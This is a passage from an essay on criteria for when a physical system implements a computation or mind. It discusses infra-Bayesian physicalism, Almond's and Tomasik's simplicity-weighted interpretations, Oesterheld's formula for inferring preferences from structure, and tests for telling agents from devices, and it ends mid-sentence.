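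Suppose the only program outputs 0 or 1, and the physical world is a lamp. In the *linked* world, the lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0. In the *unlinked* world, the lamp is off regardless. Say the output is 0, so the lamp is off in both worlds. Setting $\alpha = \{0, 1\}$ would mean that the program isn't running. We can't do this in the linked world, because the hypothesis rules out an output of 1 with the lamp off. We must have $\alpha = \{0\}$, so the linked world runs the program. In the unlinked world, the hypothesis permits an output of 1 with the lamp off, so $\alpha = \{0, 1\}$ is allowed.

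This is a counterfactual test that varies a program's output rather than the weather or the robot's input. Putnam's rock should fail it, since a sensible physical theory of the rock predicts the same molecular motions whatever a chess program would output. The test may also avoid Bishop's problem, because "R run on input X" can itself be a program, and R's branches for other inputs then don't affect whether the world runs it. But the answer depends on which hypotheses the agent favours, and Kosoy calls finding the right prior a big open problem.

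The test also needs Knightian uncertainty. If the agent is certain that the output is 0, no hypothesis allows a 1, so $\alpha = \{0\}$ in the unlinked world too. Nearly every program then counts as running. In the comments on the post, Kosoy gives the example of 2 + 2, which the universe always counts as running.

In the unlinked world, the transform allows $\alpha = \{0, 1\}$, but it also allows $\alpha = \{0\}$, because shrinking $\alpha$ only discards more cases. So it can show that a program must be running, but it can't show that a program isn't. An agent that wants the program to run still correctly prefers the linked world, because its worst case in the unlinked world is $\{0, 1\}$, where the program doesn't run. But an agent that wants the program *not* to run has the same worst case, $\{0\}$, in both worlds, so it gives both the same score and has no reason to prefer the world without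 the program.

Kosoy and Appel therefore impose a *monotonicity principle*, under which an agent's loss must never go down when fewer computational facts are manifest. Roughly, running more programs can't make things worse. Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Having either experience must be at least as good as having neither, and having both must be at least as good as having only one. It follows that destroying the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and that creating an additional, causally separate world is never bad on balance.

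This is a serious problem for a moral criterion, because we especially want one to count suffering as bad. Most people would prefer that the world not run a computation that is a mind in agony, and the original theory can't represent that preference. When a commenter objected that people easily imagine outcomes worse than death, Kosoy replied that she didn't know how to model them in the framework. She later called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to physics, describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative". *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents new definitions that remove the monotonicity requirement.

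## Weighting every interpretation by its simplicity

Chalmers's requirement of robust transitions and Aaronson's limit on how much computing a mapping may do both exclude bad interpretations. Another approach keeps every interpretation and gives each a weight. A laptop running a chess program then carries out that program to a high degree and WordStar to a tiny degree, while a wall carries out both to a tiny degree. Under this approach, no single interpretation is correct, and the degree to which a system carries out a program depends entirely on the weights.

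### Algorithm detectors

Paul Almond, a former programmer and computing teacher, developed this approach in a series of essays. He considers programs that take a description of a physical system and return the steps of some algorithm. According to Reducing Suffering, he calls these programs "algorithm detectors". A fairly short detector can find the chess program in the laptop, but only a very long one can find it in a wall.

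Almond measures the degree to which a mind exists in a system by the proportion of all possible detectors that find it there. If we weight the detectors by the universal prior, a detector's share doubles for each bit shorter it is, so a mind that a short detector can find scores high.

Counting all the detectors differs from measuring only the shortest. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that something can also be simple because it has very many codes, which the length of the shortest code doesn't reflect. For a finite system and a finite output, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, though that factor may be large.

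In *Taking Occam Seriously*, steven0461 (2009) recommended the essays to readers of the forum LessWrong, and Almond defended them in the comments. He imagined a mind in a virtual world that gradually encrypts itself, so that each step makes it slightly harder to tell that a mind is there. He thinks it would be arbitrary to pick a step at which the mind stops existing. In his view, it exists with less and less "measure".

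He also applied the idea to probabilities. Suppose there are two simulations of you, and you don't know which one you are. Both are about to look in a box, where one will see a red ball and the other a blue ball. Someone then makes the blue version slightly harder to find. If the extra difficulty is one bit, the blue version has half the weight of the red one, so you should expect blue with probability 1/3. If it is ten bits, the probability is 1/1,025. Almond points out that a rule giving even odds only to exactly equal cases would never apply in practice. A rule that ignored the difficulty altogether would also have to count the versions of you in every wall. (UDASSA, a proposal for weighting moments of experience, uses similar weights.)

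The commenter loqi objected that encryption seems to have no consequences for the mind itself. Almond agreed that having less measure wouldn't feel any different, and said that measure matters only statistically. This is awkward if we use measure as moral weight, because a minute of agony would then count for less on a computer that works with encrypted data, even though it feels the same to the person.

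Loqi also asked what happens if the mind shares its key with a few others. The answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A short detector can read the key if it is inside the system. If the key is in a drawer outside, the detector may have to contain it, and a 128-bit key can reduce the mind's weight by a factor of up to $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Moving the boundary to include the drawer could then make a person matter that much more, which is hard to believe.

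### Detectors that contain the mind

Another commenter, SilasBarta, argued that we can find WordStar in a wall only by using an interpreter so complex that it is itself the algorithm, while the wall supplies background noise. The interpreter would also have to keep growing as the wall's molecules move, whereas a computer's screen and keyboard translate its states the same way the whole time. Almond replied that a fixed interpretation, however complicated, would be enough if someone claimed only that the wall ran the program for ten seconds.

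SilasBarta then suggested comparing the length of the interpreter with the length of the algorithm it finds. Almond asked whether a mind that corresponds to a program of $10^{21}$ bits would be conscious if a detector of $10^{21}$ bits could find it, but would cease to exist if the shortest detector needed one bit more. SilasBarta answered that if your detector is longer than the algorithm, the better explanation is that you wrote a program one bit too long. He compared the wall to a computer sold on the condition that the buyer checks every answer by hand. Almond said he would want his money back, but he would also want it back if the checking took one bit less than the computer's own program, since there is no length at which the machine suddenly becomes useless.

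Almond is right that one bit can't matter so much, but the length of the algorithm still matters. A detector can always contain the whole algorithm and run it while ignoring the physical system, so the shortest detector is never much longer than the algorithm. If the shortest detector is about that long, the wall contributes nothing.

SilasBarta made another suggestion that avoids the cut-off. He said that a system partly implements an algorithm if learning about the system tells you something about the algorithm's results. One way to measure this is by the number of bits that the system saves:

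$$K(c) - K(c \mid p)$$

Here $K(c)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the computation $c$, and $K(c \mid p)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $c$ when given the system $p$. If the shortest program for $c$ is 5,000 bits long with no input, 200 bits given a laptop and 5,000 bits given a wall, the laptop saves 4,800 bits and the wall saves none. The saving falls gradually to zero as a mind becomes harder to find in the system, so there is no cutoff at which one extra bit means the system has no mind.

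By contrast, a weight of $2^{-K(c \mid p)}$ gives the wall $2^{-5000}$ and empty space about the same weight, since the detector uses neither. Almond accepts this kind of result. He thinks interpretations produce real objects, and that an interpretation could produce one from no data at all. Most people would probably prefer a criterion under which empty space contains no minds.

Measuring savings also has faults. A printed record of everything a brain did saves about as many bits as the brain does. A computer that spends a year running a 50-bit program saves at most about 50 bits, because a detector could contain the program and do the year of computation itself. Program length doesn't depend on running time, so measuring savings misses the difference Aaronson's test identifies between a system that does the computation and a mapping that does it.

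### Tomasik's weighted sum

Tomasik, who says he reached a similar idea mostly independently, makes it into a formula for moral value in his essay on Reducing Suffering:

$$\text{moral value of } p = \sum_{i \in S} V(c(p,i)) \cdot w(p,i,c(p,i))$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $p$ is the physical system, such as the five gas molecules that "ran" a Turing machine.
- $i$ is an interpretation, such as the dictionary that gave each molecule's position a meaning, and $S$ is the set of all interpretations.
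- $c(p,i)$ is the computation we get by reading $p$ according to $i$.
- $V(c)$ is the moral value of the computation $c$, which is negative if the computation is bad.
- $w(p,i,c)$ is the weight of the interpretation. For each system, the weights add up to 1.

The value of a system is therefore a weighted average of the values of all the computations we can read into it. If we replace $V$ with a function that scores how much a computation embodies an emotion, such as joy or fear, we get the system's score for that emotion. Tomasik's sentience classifier can then label the system with its highest-scoring emotions and also return its moral value.

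The formula doesn't specify the weights, and Tomasik discusses several factors that could affect them. To weight by simplicity, he suggests making $w$ proportional to $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that turns a full description of the physical system into a description of the computation at every time step. If one interpretation takes 100 bits and another takes 120, the first gets $2^{20}$ times the weight of the second, so the second computation must be about a million times as valuable to contribute equally. Measuring program length on a different reference machine could remove this difference.

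This factor can greatly reduce the weight of gerrymandered mappings. Suppose a computer's memory has 1,000 cells, and one interpretation uses the same rule in every cell for which voltages mean 1. An interpretation that chooses the meaning of each cell separately can need up to 1,000 extra bits, which divides its weight by up to $2^{1000}$. For computers that people build, we also know that a manageable mapping exists. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) notes that the designers choose the mapping, so they know it before the machine starts. But Tomasik's formula gives no special status to the designers' choice, so a shorter mapping that nobody intended would get more weight.

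Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, also uses Kolmogorov complexity to judge interpretations. Each interpretation maps physical states to the states of an abstract machine, and maps the machine's inputs to interventions on the physical system. He also requires counterfactual robustness. Millhouse uses simplicity to compare rival interpretations and wants the comparison to be objective. Tomasik instead adds all the interpretations together and regards the weights as partly a matter of choice.

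Reliability and counterfactual robustness can also raise or lower a weight. The strictest rule would set $w$ to zero unless the system would have followed every branch of the computation under the same interpretation, but Tomasik shares Bishop's doubts about requiring this. He doesn't specify a milder rule. Suppose we multiplied $2^{-K}$ by the share of possible inputs that the system would handle correctly. An interpretation that works for 90% of inputs would then get 90 times the weight of an equally simple one that works for 1%. But shortening an interpretation by seven bits would multiply its weight by 128, so a small gain in simplicity would outweigh a very large loss of robustness. Anyone who thinks robustness matters greatly needs a rule that penalises a lack of it much more heavily.

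The last factor is naturalness. A firing rate may seem a more natural way for a brain to represent a magnitude than a binary number is for a computer, because a binary number can mean many things. Tomasik argues that simplicity should already account for the extra complexity of reading binary numbers. Natural quantities can also be ambiguous. If a computer scheduled its tasks by moving little balls around, we could count the balls in a pile, but seven balls could stand for a task's rank in a list, its identity number, or the seconds since it last ran.

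### Why the simplest computations dominate

Any physical process can be interpreted as an automaton that only moves from one state to another. We choose a time and call everything before it the first state and everything after it the second. This resembles Putnam's theorem, but the interpretation is short. Tomasik notes that the implementation is also robust, because the process will pass the chosen time whatever else happens. The factors that exclude WordStar from the wall therefore don't exclude this automaton from any rock or brain.

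Suppose this interpretation of a brain takes 20 bits, while the interpretation of it as a person in pain takes 1,000. The automaton then gets $2^{980}$, or about $10^{295}$, times the weight of the person. Making the weights add up to 1 doesn't help, since it divides both by the same number. Making $V$ proportional to the number of neurons wouldn't be enough either, because a human brain has roughly 86 billion, which compensates for only about 36 of the 980 bits.

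Short computations have a similar advantage. The dictionary for five molecules at three moments has fifteen entries, whereas one for the same molecules at a thousand moments has 5,000. A contrived interpretation of a wall as a mind therefore loses much less weight if the mind lasts only an instant.

Tomasik sees two ways to respond. The value of a simple computation may be so small that its high weight doesn't matter, or we can accept that simple computations dominate, which would support his view that suffering in fundamental physics may outweigh everything else. The first response requires $V$ to shrink extremely fast as computations get simpler. Each bit of simplicity doubles the weight, so $V$ must at least halve, on average, with each bit, or the simplest computations will dominate. If it shrinks much faster, the most elaborate interpretations will dominate, including contrived ones.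 The formula then gives sensible results only if $V$ almost exactly cancels the weights that were supposed to produce those results.

The problem may be smaller when comparing actions than when adding up total moral weight. A rock has a "before" and an "after" whatever anyone does to it, so the simplest computations contribute about the same to every option, and the choice can still depend on the complex ones. This no longer holds when an action changes the number of physical systems.

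### Treating the weights as probabilities

Tomasik also compares choosing an interpretation to choosing a scientific theory. Infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists prefer the simpler ones. Suppose, then, that we pretend some random computation $c$ produced the physical system $p$ through an interpretation $i$. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each pair, which can serve as its weight:

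$$P(c,i \mid p) \propto P(p \mid c,i)\,P(c,i)$$

The prior $P(c,i)$ penalises complexity, for example by $2^{-K}$. The other factor, $P(p \mid c,i)$, is the probability of getting exactly this physical system given that computation and interpretation. High-level computations never determine every physical detail. If every voltage below 0.5 means 0, knowing that a bit is 0 doesn't tell us whether the voltage is 0.1 or 0.3. So we add a probability distribution over the voltages that could represent each bit.

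This corrects the bias towards the simplest computations, because an automaton with two states predicts almost nothing about a brain. The product of the two factors is meant to favour something between extreme simplicity and extreme detail. But the product also measures how good a physical theory is, so given enough data, it favours the system's physics.

For example, suppose a chess program and its interpretation take 100 bits to describe, and leave five bits of detail about the voltages unexplained at each step. Suppose also that the laws of physics, together with the machine's starting state, take 1,000 bits and predict every later voltage exactly. After $n$ steps the chess program scores $2^{-(100+5n)}$, while physics scores $2^{-1000}$. The chess program scores far higher at first. The scores are equal after 180 steps, and after 200 steps physics scores higher by a factor of $2^{100}$.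 A real machine's starting state would take far more bits to describe, but we count those bits only once, whereas the chess program leaves new details unexplained at every step.

In the limit, the computation is the physical system itself, and the interpretation maps everything to itself. Tomasik calls this a reasonable answer to what the system is computing, but it defeats the purpose of the exercise, because a functionalist wanted to get from particles to something more like an agent. The answer would also depend on how long we watched, so the same laptop could count as a chess player for 180 steps and as mere physics afterwards.

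We could avoid this by requiring the computation to predict only the bits and not the exact voltages. The chess program would then not have to account for noise. But by describing the machine in bits, we would already have chosen the level at which to look for a mind, which the formula was supposed to determine.

### Telling rewards from punishments

Simplicity is more useful once we have a plausible high-level description of a system and want to know what its parts mean. Suppose a system looks like a reinforcement-learning agent, meaning one that repeats actions that bring reward. It takes action A three times, receives the signals 0011, 0110 and 0111, and keeps taking A. The next three times, it receives 1111, 1011 and 1000, and then avoids A. The table shows three ways to read these signals as numbers.

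| Signal | Unsigned | Two's complement | Sign and magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0110 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0111 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1111 | 15 | −1 | −7 |
| 1011 | 11 | −5 | −3 |
| 1000 | 8 | −8 | 0 |

If the numbers are unsigned, the agent gives up A just after receiving its three largest rewards, which is possible but needs a more complicated explanation. Tomasik therefore infers that the agent probably uses a signed code, in which numbers that begin with 1 are negative. This inference assumes that a signal keeps the same meaning throughout. Simplicity favours that assumption because a change of meaning would take extra bits to specify. Tomasik compares the inference to *teleological* theories of content, on which a representation's meaning depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it.

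We can't tell from the agent's behaviour so far which signed code it uses, and how bad its experience was depends on the code. The signal 1000 is the worst one in two's complement, the standard code for signed numbers in computers, but it is neutral if the first digit is only a sign and the others give the size. We could test which code the agent uses by letting it choose between an action that brings 1111 and one that brings 1000.

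The zero point is harder to settle. If we subtract 10 from every number in the two's complement column, all six become negative, but their order doesn't change. The agent would still repeat A after the first three signals if the alternatives were worse, and avoid A after the last three if the alternatives were better. It would then always be choosing the lesser evil, and its life would contain no rewards. Specifying the shift might take four extra bits, so this reading would have a sixteenth of the weight of the simpler one. A utilitarian would consider that a lot of weight for the possibility that an apparently happy creature only ever suffers.

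The same question arises for brains. On one hypothesis, bursts of dopamine signal that things went better than expected, and bursts of serotonin signal that they went worse. Tomasik notes that the roles could just as easily have been reversed. To tell which chemical signals which outcome, we have to look at what the rest of the brain does with each one.

### Where the values come from

Even if we knew that the agent received a signal of −5, we would still need to know how bad that is. Reducing Suffering describes several ways to obtain $V$. One is to train a neural network on examples, so that it learns to predict people's judgements of familiar experiences from features such as how strongly a brain broadcasts a negative reward signal. It might output "pain" and −20. Animals can't report how they feel as people can, so for them we would have to rely on behaviour. For very simple or alien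 minds, Tomasik suggests that we may have to trust that what the network learned still applies, and perhaps adjust the results by hand.

Another way is to start from theory and decide directly how much we care about processes such as aversion, anxiety, memory formation and self-reflection. Tomasik warns that this can produce elegant principles that have too little to do with empathy. He also considers imagining oneself in the other system's place and then removing whatever mental abilities it lacks. For a cartoon character who gets beaten up, almost nothing would remain. He is reluctant to rely on this method because it deliberately projects human feelings onto things that don't have them.

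People usually make such judgements about high-level processes, not about the transitions of an automaton. When we see a rabbit run from a predator, we recognise escape behaviour without first writing out what its brain computes. But high-level descriptions also fit too many things. If reinforcement means that a system goes on doing something to a greater degree, a falling ball qualifies, because it keeps falling and falls faster. Tomasik doesn't consider this interpretation contrived, so simplicity can't exclude the ball, and we have to rely on $V$ to give its "reinforcement" almost no value.

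The weights make this task very demanding. If the automaton in a brain gets $10^{295}$ times the weight of the person, and a network mistakenly gives it even $10^{-290}$ of the value of the person's pain, the automaton contributes 100,000 times as much as the person. No training set of human experiences could teach a network to be that precise about something so unlike a human.

Tomasik admits that precise measurement is usually or always impossible, but argues that a quantity can be the right one to value even if we can only approximate it. This is a good reply for people and many animals, because we can use their reports and behaviour to correct a bad estimate. But we could never discover that we had overestimated the value of a two-state automaton, and under these weights its value can determine the total.

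## Inferring preferences from physical structure

Oesterheld's formula for *preference utilitarianism*, the view that outcomes are good to the extent that they satisfy preferences, infers goals from physical structure. For each structure in the world, it estimates what someone would have wanted if they had deliberately put that structure there. The structure fares well to the extent that the world matches those goals. Tomasik's sum requires us to decide how much each computation in a system is worth, but Oesterheld's formula doesn't need separate values for joy and pain because the goals already rank the outcomes.

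### The intentional stance

The idea goes back to Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its designer meant it to. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when this helps us predict it.

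*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples based on Dennett's. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the current position. But a mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

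The intentional stance is normally used to predict behaviour from goals. In a paper first published in *Synthese* in 2016, Oesterheld works in the opposite direction, inferring goals from physical structure.

### A hypothetical chooser

Besides cells and structures, Oesterheld uses *histories*. A history $h$ gives the state of the whole world at every time step. The world's rule $d$ determines every state after the initial state $h(0)$, with $h(n) = d(h(n-1))$. A utility function $u$ assigns a number to each whole history, so a structure's preferences can concern anything that ever happens, including events far from it.

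Oesterheld imagines meeting a very odd organism. To find out what it wants, we could put it in different environments and see what it brings about. If some quantity always goes up, the organism may be trying to increase it. But entropy increases almost everywhere, with or without the organism, so its increase isn't evidence of what the organism wants. We should also distrust very complicated or specific goals, since we can always invent one that fits the organism's behavior.

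To make this exact, he writes $str@i$ for the event that the structure $str$ exists at time step $i$, and looks for $P(u \mid str@i)$, the degree to which the utility function $u$ is the structure's goal. He includes the time step because $u$ applies to the whole history. Without the time step, identical structures at different times would share one utility function, and none of them could care about itself without caring equally about the others.

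In a purely physical world, there is no hidden fact about what a structure "really" intends. Oesterheld therefore replaces the hypothesis that $u$ is the structure's goal with the hypothesis that somebody who wanted to maximise $u$ chose the structure. We can then use Bayes' theorem:

$$P(u \mid str@i) = \frac{P(str@i \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(str@i)}$$

The likelihood $P(str@i \mid u)$ is the probability that an approximately rational chooser with goal $u$ would pick this structure. The prior $P(u)$ is how plausible the goal is before we look at the structure. Oesterheld suggests a universal prior, which favours goals that a short program can describe. The prior isn't meant to exclude evil or silly goals. The denominator is the sum of $P(str@i \mid u)\,P(u)$ over all goals, so the posteriors for each structure add up to 1.

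This formula accounts for each of the intuitions about the odd organism. A structure that serves a goal well gets a high likelihood. But if countless other structures would serve the goal equally well, as with entropy, the chooser could have picked any of them, so the likelihood of each is low. A goal invented to fit one structure has a low prior, because its description has to include the structure.

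The welfare of a structure is the average of all utility functions, weighted by their posteriors, and the value of a history is the sum over all structures and times:

$$U_{str@i} = \sum_u P(u \mid str@i)\,u(h) \qquad\qquad \sum_i \sum_{str@i} \sum_u P(u \mid str@i)\,u(h)$$

This looks like an expected utility, but the posteriors describe the degree to which a structure has each goal, not our uncertainty about its actual utility. A structure with posteriors of one half for two goals has both goals to that degree. Oesterheld also considered treating goals like diseases, of which a patient can have several or none. He chose instead to make the weights for each structure sum to 1, so more weight on one goal means less on the others. He hopes that for meaningless structures, most of the weight will go to constant utility functions, which express indifference by assigning the same number to every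 history.

### Two cells

Suppose two neighbouring cells on a larger board are each either on (1) or off (0), so the possible structures on the pair are 00, 01, 10 and 11. We allow only three goals: the constant goal, with a prior of 1/2, and "left cell on" and "both cells on", each with a prior of 1/4. A chooser picks at random among the structures that satisfy their goal.

Every structure satisfies the constant goal, so each has a likelihood of 1/4 under that goal. The structures 10 and 11 each have a likelihood of 1/2 under "left cell on", and 11 has a likelihood of 1 under "both cells on". For the structure 11, the products of prior and likelihood are 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4. Dividing each by their sum, 1/2, gives the bottom row of this table.

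| Structure | Constant goal | Left cell on | Both cells on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The goals "both cells on" and "left cell on" start with equal weight, but in structure 11 the first ends up with twice the weight of the second, because someone who cared only about the left cell would have picked 10 half the time.

To calculate welfare, let each of these two goals have utility 1 if it is satisfied at the next step and 0 if it isn't, and let the constant goal always have utility 0. If both cells stay on, the structure 11 has a welfare of 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. If the surrounding cells turn the right cell off, its welfare is only 1/4. The structure 00 has a welfare of 0 whatever happens, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

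00 drops out only because our list contains no goal that it serves. If we add "both cells off" and give all four goals a prior of 1/4, the posterior probability that 00 wants to be off is 4/5. A simplicity prior is unlikely to exclude such a simple goal, so constant functions probably will not account for the trivial agents that Oesterheld worries about.

### What the formula leaves open

Oesterheld admits that the formula doesn't settle the scale of the utility functions, and mentions restricting them all to the interval from 0 to 1. This rules out infinite utility but doesn't determine where zero should be. He calls constant functions irrelevant to decisions, which is true only if their value is zero. Suppose the constant goal in the two-cell example has utility $c$. When both cells stay as they are, 00 has a welfare of $c$ and 11 has a welfare of $c/4 + 3/4$. If $c = 0$, the satisfied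 agent in 11 makes the world better. If $c = 1$, which the interval allows, the two structures are equally good. If $c = 2$, which the interval excludes, the world would be better without the agent.

The zero point therefore determines whether it is good to create new beings and satisfy their preferences. The blogger niplav (2023) thinks that counting the preferences of possible beings has absurd consequences. We might have to breed people with a very strong desire to have been born, even if they didn't enjoy their lives much. The being that most prefers to exist could be an intricate web of diamond the size of a bacterium. A being could also prefer that as many instances of this very preference exist as possible, and maximising its satisfaction would fill the universe with copies of the preference. Oesterheld's total includes whichever structures a history contains, so it could have the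 same consequences unless the scale or the prior prevents them.

The likelihood depends on what counts as a rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't affect what is already in the closed box. If we assume evidential decision theory, a brain that takes only the closed box looks like the brain of someone who wants money, but not if we assume causal decision theory. Oesterheld concludes that specifying the likelihood seems to require determining which decision theory is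 right.

It also matters how good the chooser is at choosing. Someone who wanted to drive in a nail, and who could arrange the matter in a region however they liked, wouldn't choose a hammer lying on the floor. This is convenient, since we don't want to ascribe strong preferences to hammers. But someone who wanted to protect the environment, and who could arrange 70 kilograms of matter however they liked, would hardly choose an environmentalist. A nearly perfect chooser would be very unlikely to choose an actual person for almost any of that person's goals. A chooser who makes many mistakes avoids this problem, but then we can't easily tell which features of a structure reflect its goals and which are accidental.

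Oesterheld also doesn't specify what the chooser knows. Suppose a thirsty man reaches for a glass of water that, unknown to him, contains poison. A chooser who knew about the poison and wanted him to live wouldn't have picked a man reaching for that glass, so under the formula his reaching would be evidence that he wants to die.

Finally, nobody can compute the result, because the universal prior is incomputable. The prior does solve one technical problem. There are uncountably many utility functions, but it gives zero weight to those that no program can compute, which leaves a countable number to sum over. The sums over structures and times can still diverge. To apply the formula to the real world, we would also have to translate it into actual physics and know the state of every particle. We can't run the full formula even on a small world, so examples with a handful of goals, like the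 two cells, are a partial substitute.

### From satisfied preferences to happiness

Under preference utilitarianism, events that a person never learns about can make their life better or worse. Hedonists disagree, because they care only about how life seems from the inside. In a 2018 preprint, Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, adapts his formula to *attitudinal hedonism*, on which you are happy to the extent that you believe your preferences are satisfied. For an agent $a$ at time $i$, the hedonic welfare is

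$$H_{a@i} = \sum_u P(u \mid a@i)\;\mathbb{E}[u(h) \mid a]$$

The only change is that the expected utility given $a$ replaces the utility of the true history. To find it, we average the utility over all the histories in which an agent in exactly this physical state might occur. The idea is that a brain usually comes to believe something by learning that it is true, so we can infer the belief from the histories that tend to produce the brain's state.

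In the two-cell example, suppose that after structure 11 the left cell always stays on and the right cell stays on half the time. The preference formula gives the structure a welfare of 3/4 if the right cell stays on and 1/4 if it doesn't. The hedonic formula gives 1/4 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/2 in both cases, because the structure contains no information about which will happen.

Oesterheld gives the example of Anna, whose main aim in life is to preserve the environment. She has read books and statistics, visited the Arctic and talked to experts, and her brain contains traces of all this. If these traces indicate that the environment is in a bad state, the formula classifies her as unhappy, even if the environment has since improved.

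Oesterheld lists several faults in the formula. A complete physical description of a brain would let one deduce a great deal that the brain's owner doesn't know. People also draw the wrong conclusions from what they do know. Suppose Bob knows the accident statistics for his region, which imply that he has a 0.01% chance of dying in a car crash in the next year. He neglects base rates and thinks he is an unusually good driver, so he puts the chance at 0.0001% and is happier than the formula implies. The formula also gives old beliefs as much weight as new ones, although learning that you have won the lottery feels much better than having known it for ten years. Counting only recent changes in belief would require us to know which earlier agent is the same person as the present one. Oesterheld also suggests giving more weight to whatever the agent is currently thinking about.

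To fix the problem with beliefs, he proposes looking at the algorithm a brain implements rather than all of its physical details. But we would then need to know which algorithms a physical system implements. He acknowledges that this question is difficult, and he had avoided it by starting from goals.

### Agents and devices

Oesterheld's formula explains every structure by some goal, and indifference is the only alternative. Orseau and colleagues add another kind of explanation. They consider a system that receives inputs and returns outputs, and compare two hypotheses about it. A *device* follows a rule that specifies its outputs directly. An *agent* has a utility function and usually takes the best action for it, but takes some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

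$$P(\text{agent} \mid y, x) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the sequence of inputs and $y$ the sequence of outputs. $M_g$ is the average probability that the possible agents assign to those outputs, weighted by their priors, and $M_d$ is the same average for devices.

They tried this on a yellow triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wanted to reach one balloon. The direction of each possible device depended on its last move and the type of cell in front of it, which allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. The scores below are negative logarithms of probability, so the explanation with the lower score in each row is better.

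| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

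The results are sensible. The rule "turn right at a wall" explains the path of the wall-following triangle better than a desire to avoid walls does. The triangle that changes goals counts as an agent only if the model lets agents switch goals. Without switching, its agent score is 92.1, which is worse than its device score.

The test works here because the list of devices is limited. A universal prior over all computable devices includes programs that calculate the best action for a goal and then take it. The device explanation of any agent is therefore longer than the agent explanation by at most the length of a program that does the calculation, so skilful behaviour can favour the agent hypothesis by at most a fixed factor. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises devices for long running times. They note that everything may then look like an agent, because agents aren't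 penalised for the time they spend planning, and suggest penalising complicated goals twice as heavily to compensate. The number of agents we find therefore depends on how the prior penalises computation, and that choice would have a large effect on moral weights.

### Adapting when the world changes

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping the flow. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) worry in *Discovering Agents* that a test like Orseau's, which considers only what a system actually does, could mistake this rock for an agent. Such a test also reveals little about a system that makes a single yes-or-no decision, since no explanation is much shorter than the decision itself. *Discovering Agents* defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way, which excludes the rock because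 it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left square. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left gets it 30%. If we change the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start choosing left.

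The same kind of experiment can show what the mouse wants for its own sake. If we make the cheese appear or not regardless of where the mouse ends up, and then make the floor more slippery, the mouse has no reason to adapt, so it must have cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that an algorithm based on such experiments correctly identifies decisions and goals, and which decisions and goals belong to the same agent. The proof assumes that agents make the best choice in every situation, and that the experimenter can change how every part of the world works and let the agents adapt. No experiment on a real animal meets these conditions, so the theorem clarifies the definition more than it helps us apply it.

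Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired its heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, the process of training an AI system by reinforcement learning counts as an agent, but the finished system generally doesn't if it can no longer learn.

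Including a system's creation process as part of the agent makes sense for predicting where goal-directed behaviour comes from, but is less suitable for assigning moral weight. An insect with fixed instincts wouldn't be an agent, but the insect together with its evolution might be, and we would then have to ask what the combined system wants. As niplav points out, evolution may be agent-like enough to have preferences, but we hardly owe it a large share of our resources to spend on copying DNA.

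The definition also requires a kind of counterfactual robustness, so Bishop's argument about deleted branches applies to it. Suppose a mouse lost its ability to adapt but kept running to the right, where the cheese still was. Under the definition, it would no longer be an agent, even though its present behaviour would be the same.

### How strongly a system pursues a goal

A moral criterion might need degrees of agency, which Kenton's definition doesn't provide. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a goal predicts its decisions, compared with random guessing. They don't want to assume that the system is good at pursuing the goal. For every level of success that is possible, they therefore take the most random way of behaving that achieves it, and use whichever of these models predicts the system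 best:

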